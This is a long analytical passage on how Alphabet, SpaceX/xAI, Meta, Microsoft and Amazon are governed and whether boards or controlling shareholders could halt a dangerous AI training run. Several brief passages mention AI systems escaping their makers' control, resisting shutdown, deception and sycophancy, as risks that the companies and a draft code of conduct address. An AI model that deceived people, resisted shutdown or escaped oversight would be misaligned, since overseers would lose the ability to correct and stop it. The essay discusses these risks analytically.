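DeepMind's safety board met only once, in August 2015, when Musk hosted it at SpaceX's headquarters near Los Angeles. That December, Musk and a group of AI researchers, several of whom had worked at DeepMind, announced a competing lab, OpenAI. Some of those who left DeepMind thought a nonprofit would be a safer place to develop AI than a company owned by Alphabet.

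Musk had invested in DeepMind partly to monitor AI's development, and he distrusted Hassabis. In a 2016 email to OpenAI's leaders, later made public in litigation, he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". This gave Google a good reason to stop telling him about the lab's plans. It could have replaced him and called another meeting, but it let the board lapse.

A safety board needs a meeting schedule, a right to information and someone required to convene it. DeepMind's safety board met only once, so it could hardly have learned of a danger in time to recommend a pause.

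### Project Mario

Google announced in the same month that it would reorganise under a new holding company, Alphabet. Search, advertising and phones would stay inside Google, while more speculative ventures would become separate companies alongside it. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of these companies, as the self-driving car project later did under the name Waymo. Ruth Porat, then the group's chief financial officer, and other executives refused. They considered AI too strategically important to separate from Google, and pointed out that DeepMind's only customer was Google, while Waymo could expect many.

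The founders then tried to change how the lab was governed. Mallaby describes talks, code-named Project Mario, about a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members. If such a board decided by simple majority, each side would need two of the independent members to reach the required five votes. With their support, DeepMind could have stopped a training run against Alphabet's wishes, and Alphabet would have needed the same number to restart it.

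This arrangement would have achieved little if Alphabet could dismiss the board. Under section 168 of Britain's Companies Act, shareholders with a simple majority of votes can remove a director at any time, whatever the company has promised that director. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed a company to get round this rule by giving a director's shares extra votes whenever the other shareholders tried to remove that director. An organisation with no shareholders would avoid the problem more completely. According to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, DeepMind's founders had proposed a legal structure like those that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology.

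Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in the reorganisation, objected that AI was core to Google. The company already used machine learning to rank search results and select advertisements, and from 2016 Pichai told the public that computing was entering an "AI-first" era. A board that could halt DeepMind's research for safety reasons could also have withheld that research from Google, which was funding it. Pichai could have considered this a bad deal for Google even if he took the founders' fears seriously.

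The founders also planned to leave, backed by $5 billion of outside money, Mallaby writes, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and one of OpenAI's first donors, pledged $1 billion of it. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told employees that they intended to break away from Google.

In 2018 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of a deal's main points. It provided for $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year. That was generous for a lab with no outside customers, but in the five years to 2024 DeepMind used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses, or about $1.9 billion a year. An independent DeepMind would probably have had to ask Google or new investors for more money well before the ten years were up, and whoever provided it could have set new conditions.

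The parties never turned the term sheet into a binding contract. The talks had ended by 2021, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarizes the Journal's story. Ethical oversight of DeepMind went to a council made up mostly of senior Google executives instead of an independent board.

### What the founders would have left behind

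The threat to leave was weaker than it sounded, despite the $5 billion. Under Britain's Patents Act 1977, an invention that an employee makes in the course of normal duties belongs to the employer, and copyright law has a similar rule for code. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, belonged to a company that Google owned. Hassabis could have taken his reputation, his knowledge and any colleagues who chose to follow him. The patents, code and trained models would have stayed, and Google could have hired others to continue the work.

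If a lab's leaders resigned because the parent company refused to pause, their departure might delay a project by months, and the publicity could embarrass the parent. But they could not take a dangerous model with them or stop others from finishing it.

Employment contracts can make leaving harder still. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind was holding some British staff to clauses that barred them from working for a competitor for up to a year, while still paying their salary. English courts enforce such clauses if they go no further than the employer reasonably needs. California, where Google has its headquarters, generally refuses to enforce them, so a researcher doing the same job in Mountain View could join a rival immediately. The clauses delay moves to competitors more than they prevent them. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout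 led to the unraveling* that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for predicting the structure of proteins, left for Anthropic in June 2026.

Google also controlled DeepMind's income. The lab reported revenue of more than $7.8 billion over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of the group. A parent that is its lab's only customer can make the lab look profitable or unprofitable by changing what it pays. Google lent the lab money too, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. DeepMind needed approval even for small sums. Before the match with Lee, Hassabis promised the winner $1 million without asking Google first, and some of Alphabet's finance staff were unhappy that they had to find the money quickly.

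Computing power has since become the larger constraint. Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). That is almost fourteen times what the term sheet would have given DeepMind over a decade. No lab could quickly replace a budget that size if its parent withdrew it. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to underperformance with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities".

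If a lab's safety staff held up a model, the parent company could give the chips to another team and let it build something similar. The parent could also impose a pause within hours by taking the chips away, even if the lab's leaders wanted to continue.

### Two experiments with outsiders

While the founders were negotiating over an independent board, DeepMind and Google each tried a weaker form of outside scrutiny.

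DeepMind set up a panel of independent reviewers for its health business in 2016. The business's app, Streams, warned hospital staff when a patient's kidneys might be failing, and the Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The nine reviewers could investigate what they liked and publish their findings. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law when it shared the records. The following year the panel urged DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its links to Alphabet.

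In November 2018 Google announced that it was taking over Streams and the team behind it. DeepMind said the review panel had suited a British business but was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel closed. The reviewers had done much of what DeepMind asked of them. They lost their role because the parent company moved the business they were reviewing, and they had no vote on that decision.

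Google's own attempt was much shorter. On 26 March 2019 it named eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and advise on difficult questions about AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

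The council could only have given advice, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether an outside body with real authority would work. It does show how hard it is to choose the members of such a body. Google had wanted a range of political opinion, and staff saw one of the appointments as an insult to their colleagues. A body that could halt a product worth billions would face far more pressure over its membership, from politicians and investors as well as employees.

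### Whether influence can replace a veto

Google co-founder Sergey Brin argued against outside overseers. Musk's conduct in 2015 is the best evidence for that position. People who understand frontier AI well enough to judge a training run often work for a competitor, invest in one or are thinking of starting one. People without such ties may depend on the lab's own staff to explain the test results. An outsider also loses little by stopping a safe project.

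A company can reduce these difficulties by barring overseers from holding interests in rivals, paying them properly and giving them their own technical staff. Insiders also have conflicts of interest. Brin's fortune consists largely of Alphabet shares, and he would lose a great deal of money if a long pause let OpenAI or Anthropic take Google's customers.

Hassabis came to believe that influence works better than formal governance structures. This view is reasonable. A lab makes hundreds of decisions about what to train, which abilities to test and how long to work on safeguards, and most of them never come before a board. An executive whom the chief executive trusts can shape these decisions early, when changing course is easier. Formal powers may also fail when used, as OpenAI's directors discovered when they dismissed Sam Altman.

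For a while, Hassabis seemed to have been right. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of both (Fortune, 2023). He now ran the development of Google's most important models, which he had never done as head of a partly independent lab in London. A year later, according to *Building for our AI future*, Google moved its research division's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled."

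Yet Google carried out the merger to go faster. Pichai said that it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and Hassabis got the job because Google needed to catch up with OpenAI. An executive who gains influence by helping a company speed up may lose some of it when he asks the company to stop. Nobody outside Google knows whether Hassabis ever asked for a serious pause, so his influence has not been publicly tested in this way.

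This kind of influence also depends on what one person wants. *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, describes a tension between Hassabis's ambition to be a pure scientist and his ambition to play a pivotal part in humanity's dealings with another intelligence. Around 2019, OpenAI's leaders suggested that if either lab came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should then work together, which they hoped would keep both from cutting corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to continue alone. He may have had good reasons to doubt OpenAI, but he rejected an arrangement that would have limited his own control of AGI after arguing for years that Google should not have sole control of it.

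The strongest reason for wanting a formal structure is that it can outlast the people who set it up. An independent director's successor would have had the same vote, but Hassabis's standing with Pichai was personal, and his job changed in August 2026.

### The changes of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Pichai told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he was giving up day-to-day management to focus on "the big picture". He kept his position at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over Gemini and frontier research as a senior vice president, reporting to Pichai.

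In most companies the chair leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and its new head answers to Pichai. Pichai described Hassabis's part in the lab's work as "advising across models and research". Before the change, Hassabis could presumably have stopped a Gemini training run and then defended the decision to Pichai. Now he would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to stop it.

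How much this matters depends on how much Hassabis was doing before. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argues that the announcement meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Pichai's 2025 appointment of Kavukcuoglu as Google's chief AI architect supports this view. Kavukcuoglu reported directly to Pichai in that role but still reported to Hassabis as the lab's technology chief, according to Reuters. An engineer told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

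If Peers is right, the case for relying on an executive's influence looks even weaker. A parent can remove a director only through a formal, recorded step, but it can reduce an executive's influence by changing who attends which meetings and who reports to whom. Hassabis may already have lost much of his practical authority over Gemini by the time Google announced that he was stepping back.

Three engineers who spoke to Nolan saw the change as part of a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that some employees drew the same conclusion from job titles, since Hassabis had been a chief executive and Kavukcuoglu was only a senior vice president. A Google spokesperson disputed this, telling Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research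 autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

Google grants this kind of research autonomy and can take it back. It may protect a scientist who wants to spend two years on an unfashionable idea, but it would not allow DeepMind to withhold Gemini from the rest of Google, which builds it into search and sells it to businesses.

Google was also under commercial pressure when it made the change. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates, and prominent researchers had gone to competitors. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced the same day that he was leaving to start a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that being outside a public company would leave room for decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. But Alphabet is a founding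 investor in Dean's company and will supply its computing power, so Alphabet will be able to pressure it in some of the same ways it can pressure DeepMind.

Google's position had improved by November, after it released four new Gemini models. According to Morris, in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero" and that reaching AGI first was the lab's fixed aim. He attributed much of the recent progress to AI systems that help improve their successors. He said Google would keep people overseeing the process, because it could otherwise lose control of a system more intelligent than its makers. If those overseers ever concluded that the process should stop, they would be asking Google to delay its highest priority.

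### Where the safety staff sit

Later in August, Google began moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs, which handles the company's lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email, and *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises it. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically.

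Staff told managers that the move would reduce their independence and their knowledge of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by the whistleblower advocacy group Blueprint for Free Speech, adds a concern that the team will find it harder to detect threats. It relies on the same Journal report, so it does not independently confirm the staff's account.

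Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products. This argument has some merit, because a tester who reports to the head of Gemini depends for promotion on someone who wants the model released, and a separate department removes that problem. Banks keep risk managers apart from traders for the same reason.

However, Global Affairs is an odd choice if independence is the aim. Its job includes persuading governments to adopt rules that suit Google, and a finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon would make that job harder. Distance from the engineers also matters. In 2024 Google thought responsibility staff would work better close to the people building the models, but in 2026 it moved a similar team away from them. If the testers now find out about new models later than they used to, their warnings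 are more likely to arrive after the training run is finished and the launch date is set.

DeepMind also has two internal safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the lab's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, chair it, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The AGI Safety Council, which Legg leads, focuses on extreme risks from future systems. Google's Frontier Safety Framework has named both councils among the bodies that may review the company's response when a model crosses a threshold.

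Council members are experts and see the work early, which the outsiders of 2015 and 2019 never did. But they are also employees whom Google can reassign. Neither council has a published right to overrule Pichai or to take a disagreement to Alphabet's directors. If a council advised against a release and Pichai went ahead, the public would probably learn of it only from a leak.

### Alphabet's directors and founders

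Alphabet's board is the first board above DeepMind with real power over Pichai. In 2025 it had ten members, including Pichai, Page and Brin, and John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University, chaired it. Hassabis did not have a seat. The directors could order a pause at DeepMind, but they also oversee search, YouTube, cloud computing and Waymo, and they would normally hear about a dangerous model from Pichai or people who work for him.

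In 2024 some shareholders proposed that Alphabet add AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit committee, which handled most questions of risk. The board recommended voting against the proposal, and it failed. Shareholders had also sued Alphabet's directors for failing to prevent violations of competition law. In 2025 the company agreed to settle, promising to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a board committee devoted solely to risk and compliance. That committee would be a sensible place to send a warning about a model, particularly if the model might break a safety law.

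Page and Brin have final authority over Alphabet if they vote together. They own most of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one and Class C shares carry none. In 2025 they held just over half of the votes between them, but neither had a majority alone. Together they could replace the directors, who could then replace Pichai. If they disagreed about a pause, the other shareholders' votes would decide the outcome.

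The founders' votes protect Pichai from pressure by the stock market. Morris writes that Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a single day in October 2026, after its AI spending plans alarmed investors. No outside investor can force Pichai out while the founders support him, and the same would be true if he called a long halt to Gemini with their agreement.

Brin would face that decision as an owner who also works on Google's AI. He came out of retirement after ChatGPT appeared, and one of the engineers who spoke to Nolan called him "incredibly hands-on". Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California in 2025 to be nearer to Google's leaders, particularly Brin. If DeepMind's safety staff took a warning about Gemini to Alphabet's board, one of the directors hearing it would be Brin, who has been helping to build the model.

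## Who holds the votes: Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon

Alphabet's founders can overrule its board only if they agree with each other. At SpaceX and Meta, one person has enough votes to choose the directors alone. Microsoft and Amazon have no such person, and their directors answer to many funds and individuals, none of whom can give them orders. Any of these boards could vote to stop a training run, but the distribution of shareholder votes affects how long that decision would last.

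### How Elon Musk's votes add up

The share counts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) are enough to calculate how much control Musk kept when the company listed in June 2026. The figures below exclude his unexercised options.

| | Shares | Votes per share | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, all holders | 7.38 billion | 1 | 7.38 billion |
| Class B, all holders | 5.70 billion | 10 | 56.96 billion |
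| Musk's Class A | 0.85 billion | 1 | 0.85 billion |
| Musk's Class B | 5.22 billion | 10 | 52.19 billion |

Musk owned about 46% of the shares but had 82.4% of the votes, or about 53 billion of 64.3 billion. His share of the votes would fall to 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to buy more stock.

Before the listing, Musk held 85.1% of the votes, according to SpaceX, which included 350 million Class B shares he could obtain by exercising options. Counted the same way, he held 84.4% afterwards. Selling 556 million new shares to the public therefore reduced his voting power by less than one percentage point.

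Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has not yet earned. He will earn a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million depend on market value and on data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. The unearned shares carry a fifth of all the votes, but he would still have 78% without them.

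Musk could also sell most of his stake and keep control. A Class B share normally turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it, so each sale reduces the total number of votes, and Musk needs fewer of them for a majority. If he sold all his Class A shares and most of his Class B shares, while the other Class B holders kept theirs, he would need about 12% of the company's shares to hold a majority of the votes.

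Musk would need even fewer shares to control the board. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B shares exist. Other people held about 477 million Class B shares at the listing, so he could outvote them with slightly more than that, or about 3.6% of the company.

### A board that cannot dismiss its chief executive

SpaceX planned to have eight directors when it listed. Its charter lets Class B holders choose 51 per cent of the board, rounded up, which gives them five of the eight seats. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk has a majority in that vote too.

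SpaceX's directors cannot replace Musk as chief executive if they lose confidence in his judgement about a dangerous model. Under the charter, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he held 91.6% of the Class B shares after the listing. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this provision "not common", according to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* adds that other significant corporate changes are nearly impossible without Musk's support.

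The directors could still vote to halt a training run. But Musk could then remove the five Class B directors without giving a reason, by signing a document instead of calling a shareholders' meeting. He could fill the empty seats the same way, so he could end a pause on the day the board ordered it.

Directors who opposed Musk could put pressure on him only through publicity. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies. If several SpaceX directors resigned over a model they thought unsafe, regulators, customers and staff would learn of it within days. That might influence Musk, but it would not oblige him to do anything.

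### What a controlled company can leave out

Because SpaceX is a controlled company, Nasdaq's rules do not require it to have a majority-independent board or independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. It must still have a fully independent audit committee.

A company can qualify for these exemptions without using them all. Meta is also a controlled company, but most of its directors are independent (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026, *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*). Dastin, Kerber and Wang cite a 2024 National Association of Corporate Directors study that found insiders held a majority of board seats at only 3% to 4% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares.

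SpaceX classed five of its eight directors as independent, so its board met a standard that the company did not have to meet. The exchange's test for independence mainly covers employment, family ties and payments, not willingness to disagree with Musk. One of the five, Ira Ehrenpreis, also sits on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company, and another, Steve Jurvetson, was on it until 2020.

A third independent director, Donald Harrison, runs partnerships and corporate development at Google, which sells models that compete with Grok. If SpaceX's board had to decide whether to stop training a Grok model, Harrison might give excellent advice, but Musk could easily dismiss his vote for a pause as an attempt to help Google. Luke Nosek, who is also independent under the exchange's rules, sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it, so at least one independent director has some experience overseeing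 an AI lab.

Antonio Gracias, whom SpaceX did not class as independent, has a more direct financial interest in its AI work. His investment firm, Valor, leases computing equipment to xAI's subsidiaries under three agreements worth about $20.2 billion in total. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, so a short pause might cost Valor nothing. But if SpaceX left the AI business, further such leases would be unlikely.

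SpaceX told investors that it would have two board committees, one for auditing financial statements and legal compliance and one for pay and nominations. It did not list AI safety among the main duties of either. The whole board oversees the company's most significant risks, while management is directly responsible for assessing and reducing them. The board can create more committees, as Boeing's did when it set up one for aerospace safety after the 737 MAX crashes. Until SpaceX's board does something similar for AI, a researcher with safety concerns has no obvious group of directors to approach except the full board, which Musk chairs.

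### How xAI lost its separate purpose

In March 2023, Musk became chief executive of xAI and signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that urged labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab stopped. xAI announced itself that July and released its first Grok model in November.

xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, so the public learned of the change more than a year after it happened. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly abandoning its own public mission.

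Public benefit corporation status is weak protection when one owner has most of the votes, because that owner can usually give it up. Delaware used to require holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve a conversion to an ordinary corporation, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the charter requires more. A mission lasts longer if someone other than the controlling shareholder has to agree to change it.

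In March 2025 xAI took over X, Musk's social network, and in February 2026 SpaceX acquired the combined company. SpaceX accounts for both mergers as transactions between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. He could have replaced xAI's board if it had refused the second merger to keep the lab focused on safety.

The merger made a pause of a few months easier to afford, but abandoning frontier AI would disrupt the plan that SpaceX's investors backed. An independent xAI depended on raising money for its next model, and a long halt might have scared off its investors. SpaceX also earns money from rockets and from Starlink, its satellite internet service, so it could pay idle researchers for longer. But it planned to spend part of the money from its listing on AI computing, and it is planning data centres in orbit on the assumption that demand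 for AI will keep growing.

### What SpaceX told investors about AI risk

A prospectus must warn investors about the main ways they could lose money, so it gives some idea of which dangers a company's lawyers take seriously. In its filings, SpaceX mentions deepfakes, misinformation, sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear) and "AI deception". It warns that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could produce explicit or abusive material. It also discloses investigations into claims that people used its products to make sexual images without consent, including images depicting children.

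These warnings describe harm to other people as a source of fines, lawsuits and lost users, which is normal in a prospectus, given its purpose. SpaceX treats safety regulation the same way, warning that rules such as the EU's AI Act, California's law on frontier AI and a similar New York law could "delay or halt deployment of new systems". So the prospectus presents a compulsory pause to shareholders as a risk to the business, whatever risk the pause might prevent.

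The filings also show how a lab that owns its data centres could reduce the cost of stopping. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, including about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, after a lower initial rate, under agreements that run to May 2029. If SpaceX stopped training Grok, it could offer the idle chips to Anthropic or another customer. SpaceX would lose less money, but AI development overall might not pause, because another lab would be training models on the same machines.

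After the first three months, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their supply agreements with 90 days' notice. Musk therefore has some influence over a competitor's pace as well as his own lab's. Anthropic also uses other suppliers, so SpaceX could slow its work but probably not stop it.

### What Texas law lets SpaceX restrict

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. The judge had found that Tesla's board lacked independence when it approved the package. In December 2025, Musk won a ruling that restored the pay. David Larcker, a Stanford professor who studies corporate governance, told Dastin and colleagues that controlled-company status seems to ease some of what has been "legally painful for Tesla". Texas law eases some of the other legal problems Tesla has faced.

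Texas wrote the business judgment rule into statute in 2025. Its courts must presume that the directors and officers of a company such as SpaceX acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and in obedience to the law. To win a claim against them, a shareholder must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove, with specific facts, a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law.

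This protection covers decisions not to act as well as decisions to act, so SpaceX's directors are safe from most lawsuits whether or not they pause development. The difference from Delaware would matter most after an accident. Blue Bell's shareholders could sue because the ice cream company's board had no system for hearing about food safety. A SpaceX shareholder with a similar complaint about AI would have to persuade a Texas court that the board's neglect amounted to intentional misconduct or fell into one of the other categories.

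Few shareholders could start such a case. Texas lets a listed company require that anyone suing on its behalf own up to 3% of its shares, and SpaceX chose the maximum. At the expected offering price of $135, a 3% stake was worth about $53 billion. Besides Musk, only Gracias, through Valor's funds, was listed in SpaceX's ownership table with more than 3%. Other investors can combine their holdings to reach the threshold. By comparison, an investor with $2 million of Anthropic's shares can sue its directors for failing to balance the public's interests against profit.

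SpaceX's bylaws send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, without a jury, and bar class actions unless the company agrees to one. If a court refuses to send a case there, the dispute goes to arbitration. SpaceX also adopted the tight limits on shareholder proposals that Texas allows. A federal judge has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but SpaceX acknowledges that courts could still strike down some of these rules.

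Texas law mainly weakens the shareholders who might otherwise have acted on SpaceX's behalf when its directors did not. California can still enforce its frontier AI law against SpaceX regardless of where the company is incorporated, and someone injured by a model can sue without owning shares.

SpaceX's charter also lets Musk own or run competing businesses, and he has no duty to offer SpaceX the business opportunities he finds. Even if its directors managed to sustain a pause, he could start similar work at Tesla or a new company. SpaceX would keep its trained models and code, as Google would have kept DeepMind's if Hassabis had left. But Musk, unlike DeepMind's founders, could pay for a new lab himself.

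### What a controlling shareholder owes in Delaware

Ordinary shareholders can vote however they like, even for selfish reasons. Delaware holds a controlling shareholder to a higher standard, because that person can use the company at the other owners' expense. Since March 2025, Delaware law has defined a controlling shareholder as someone who has a majority of the votes, the right to elect most of the board, or at least a third of the votes and enough managerial power to have as much practical control as a majority holder.

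The 2025 amendments gave controllers more legal protection. Approval by either a committee of disinterested directors or the other shareholders now protects most deals between a controller and the company, such as a sale to the company, from challenge. Previously, a controller who wanted full protection needed both, and both are still necessary when the controller buys out the other shareholders. The amendments also freed controllers from paying damages for carelessness.

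Those rules concern deals that give the controller something the other shareholders do not get. A refusal to pause usually involves no such deal. If Mark Zuckerberg kept training a risky model at Meta and the company's share price rose, every shareholder would gain in proportion to their holding. A court would be more suspicious if a controller paused AI work at one company while a rival lab the controller also owned continued its own.

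A 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown is closer to a dispute over a pause. A committee of directors planned to liquidate much of the business. The controlling shareholder, Edward Lampert, thought this would destroy value, so he removed two directors and changed the bylaws to obstruct the plan. Laster, who also decided the Meta case about shareholders' wider portfolios, held that a controller who votes to change a company's course must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. He found that Lampert had met this standard, because Lampert had looked into the plan and honestly believed it was a mistake. But Laster ordered Lampert to pay damages over a later buyout, because the price was unfair.

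Under that reasoning, a controller who looked into the evidence and concluded in good faith that a pause would damage the company could remove the directors who had ordered it. A controller who never read the safety team's report would be in a weaker position. Since 2025, though, controllers do not have to pay damages even for gross carelessness, so shareholders would have to show disloyalty or bad faith to win damages, or else ask the court to reinstate the directors.

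The amendments also limited which internal documents shareholders can request before they sue. Shareholders can normally get minutes and papers that went to the board, but not executives' emails. If a researcher warned a controlling chief executive by email and nobody told the board, shareholders would find it hard to learn about the warning in time to use it.

### Meta and its superintelligence lab

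Zuckerberg's 60% of the votes at Meta also comes from Class B shares with ten votes each. He is both chairman and chief executive. In 2019 The Verge published a leaked recording in which he told staff that he would have been fired at several points without voting control.

In June 2025 Zuckerberg combined Meta's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs. He put Alexandr Wang in charge as chief AI officer, after Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Wang's data company, Scale AI. The lab is a division of Meta, so if Wang disagreed with Zuckerberg over a training run, he would be disagreeing with his employer.

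In 2025, Meta's board had an audit and risk oversight committee generally responsible for the company's major risks, and a warning about a dangerous model would most naturally go to it. Its members are independent directors, who could hire experts and question Wang's staff without asking Zuckerberg. They could also recommend that the full board halt development. But Zuckerberg can replace all of them, which is the same difficulty SpaceX's directors face.

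Zuckerberg has shown that he will use his votes to resist investors. In October 2022 Meta's shares fell by almost a quarter in one day, partly because he planned to keep spending heavily on virtual reality despite shareholders' calls to cut back. He laid off 11,000 people the next month but kept the virtual reality programme, whose division lost more than $17 billion in 2024. A chief executive without voting control might have lost his job over this, and a safety pause could cost Meta less.

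Mark Zuckerberg's statements about AI suggest he would be reluctant to order a pause. In a July 2025 post, he acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Two months later, he said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the bigger risk was moving too slowly and missing out on superintelligence. His votes would protect him whether he paused development or continued it.

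### Microsoft and Amazon

The largest investors in Microsoft and Amazon include index fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which hold shares on behalf of millions of savers. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, held less than a tenth of its shares in 2025, and each share carried one vote. Directors at both companies stand for election every year, and most are independent.

A majority of Microsoft's directors could therefore order a pause and dismiss Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive, if he refused to carry it out. No one could immediately reverse the decision. Shareholders who objected would have to sell their shares, complain, or run their own candidates at the next annual meeting, which might be many months away. That delay may give the board enough protection to complete a pause of three to six months.

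Investors with few votes can still exert pressure. In 2013 the investment fund ValueAct held less than 1% of Microsoft and was pressing for change. That August, Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, announced that he would retire, and a week later Microsoft agreed to offer the fund a board seat. Other investors were also unhappy, and a fund in that position needs only enough of their support that it could win a vote.

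Stock market pressure can also favour slowing down. Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars in market value in October 2026 after alarm about how much it planned to spend on AI. Investors who dislike heavy spending on chips might welcome a pause that postponed some of it, but they would be less pleased with a pause that left finished data centres idle while customers moved to a competitor.

Microsoft's own lab is fairly new to the frontier. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI prevented it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until October 2025. The next month Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now heads Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team. In December he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might escape its makers' control. Suleyman leads a division, so keeping that promise would depend on chief executive Satya Nadella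 and the board. The board's environmental, social and public policy committee has overseen responsible AI as part of its work.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. The draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model would have to accept being shut down, and fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

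The code could make a pause easier to carry out, because a model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop. But the code is about how models behave, and a company also needs rules about which managers can stop a training run. At Microsoft, for example, even a perfectly obedient model would keep working until executives chose to stop it.

Amazon develops its own models, called Nova. In December 2025 it put them in the same organisation as its chip design, under Peter DeSantis, a long-serving executive. DeSantis is therefore responsible for the models and also has an interest in keeping Amazon's chips in use. Amazon had no board committee devoted to AI in 2024, when its shareholders voted down a proposal to create one.

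Microsoft and Amazon would lose less business by pausing their own labs than OpenAI or Anthropic would. Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, sells access to Claude through its cloud business. If Amazon found something alarming in a new Nova model and stopped training it, most of its AI customers would hardly notice. That makes a pause more likely at these two companies but also less useful, since their customers would keep using models from labs that had not stopped.

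### Whether founder control makes a pause more likely

The argument for founder control is that a founder can accept years of lower profits for the sake of safety, while a hired chief executive may lose the job after a few bad quarters. Musk and Zuckerberg could each announce a one-year halt, and other shareholders could not vote them out. A founder who understood the technology could also act earlier, stopping on a suspicion, while a board might need proof before most of its directors agreed that a model was dangerous.

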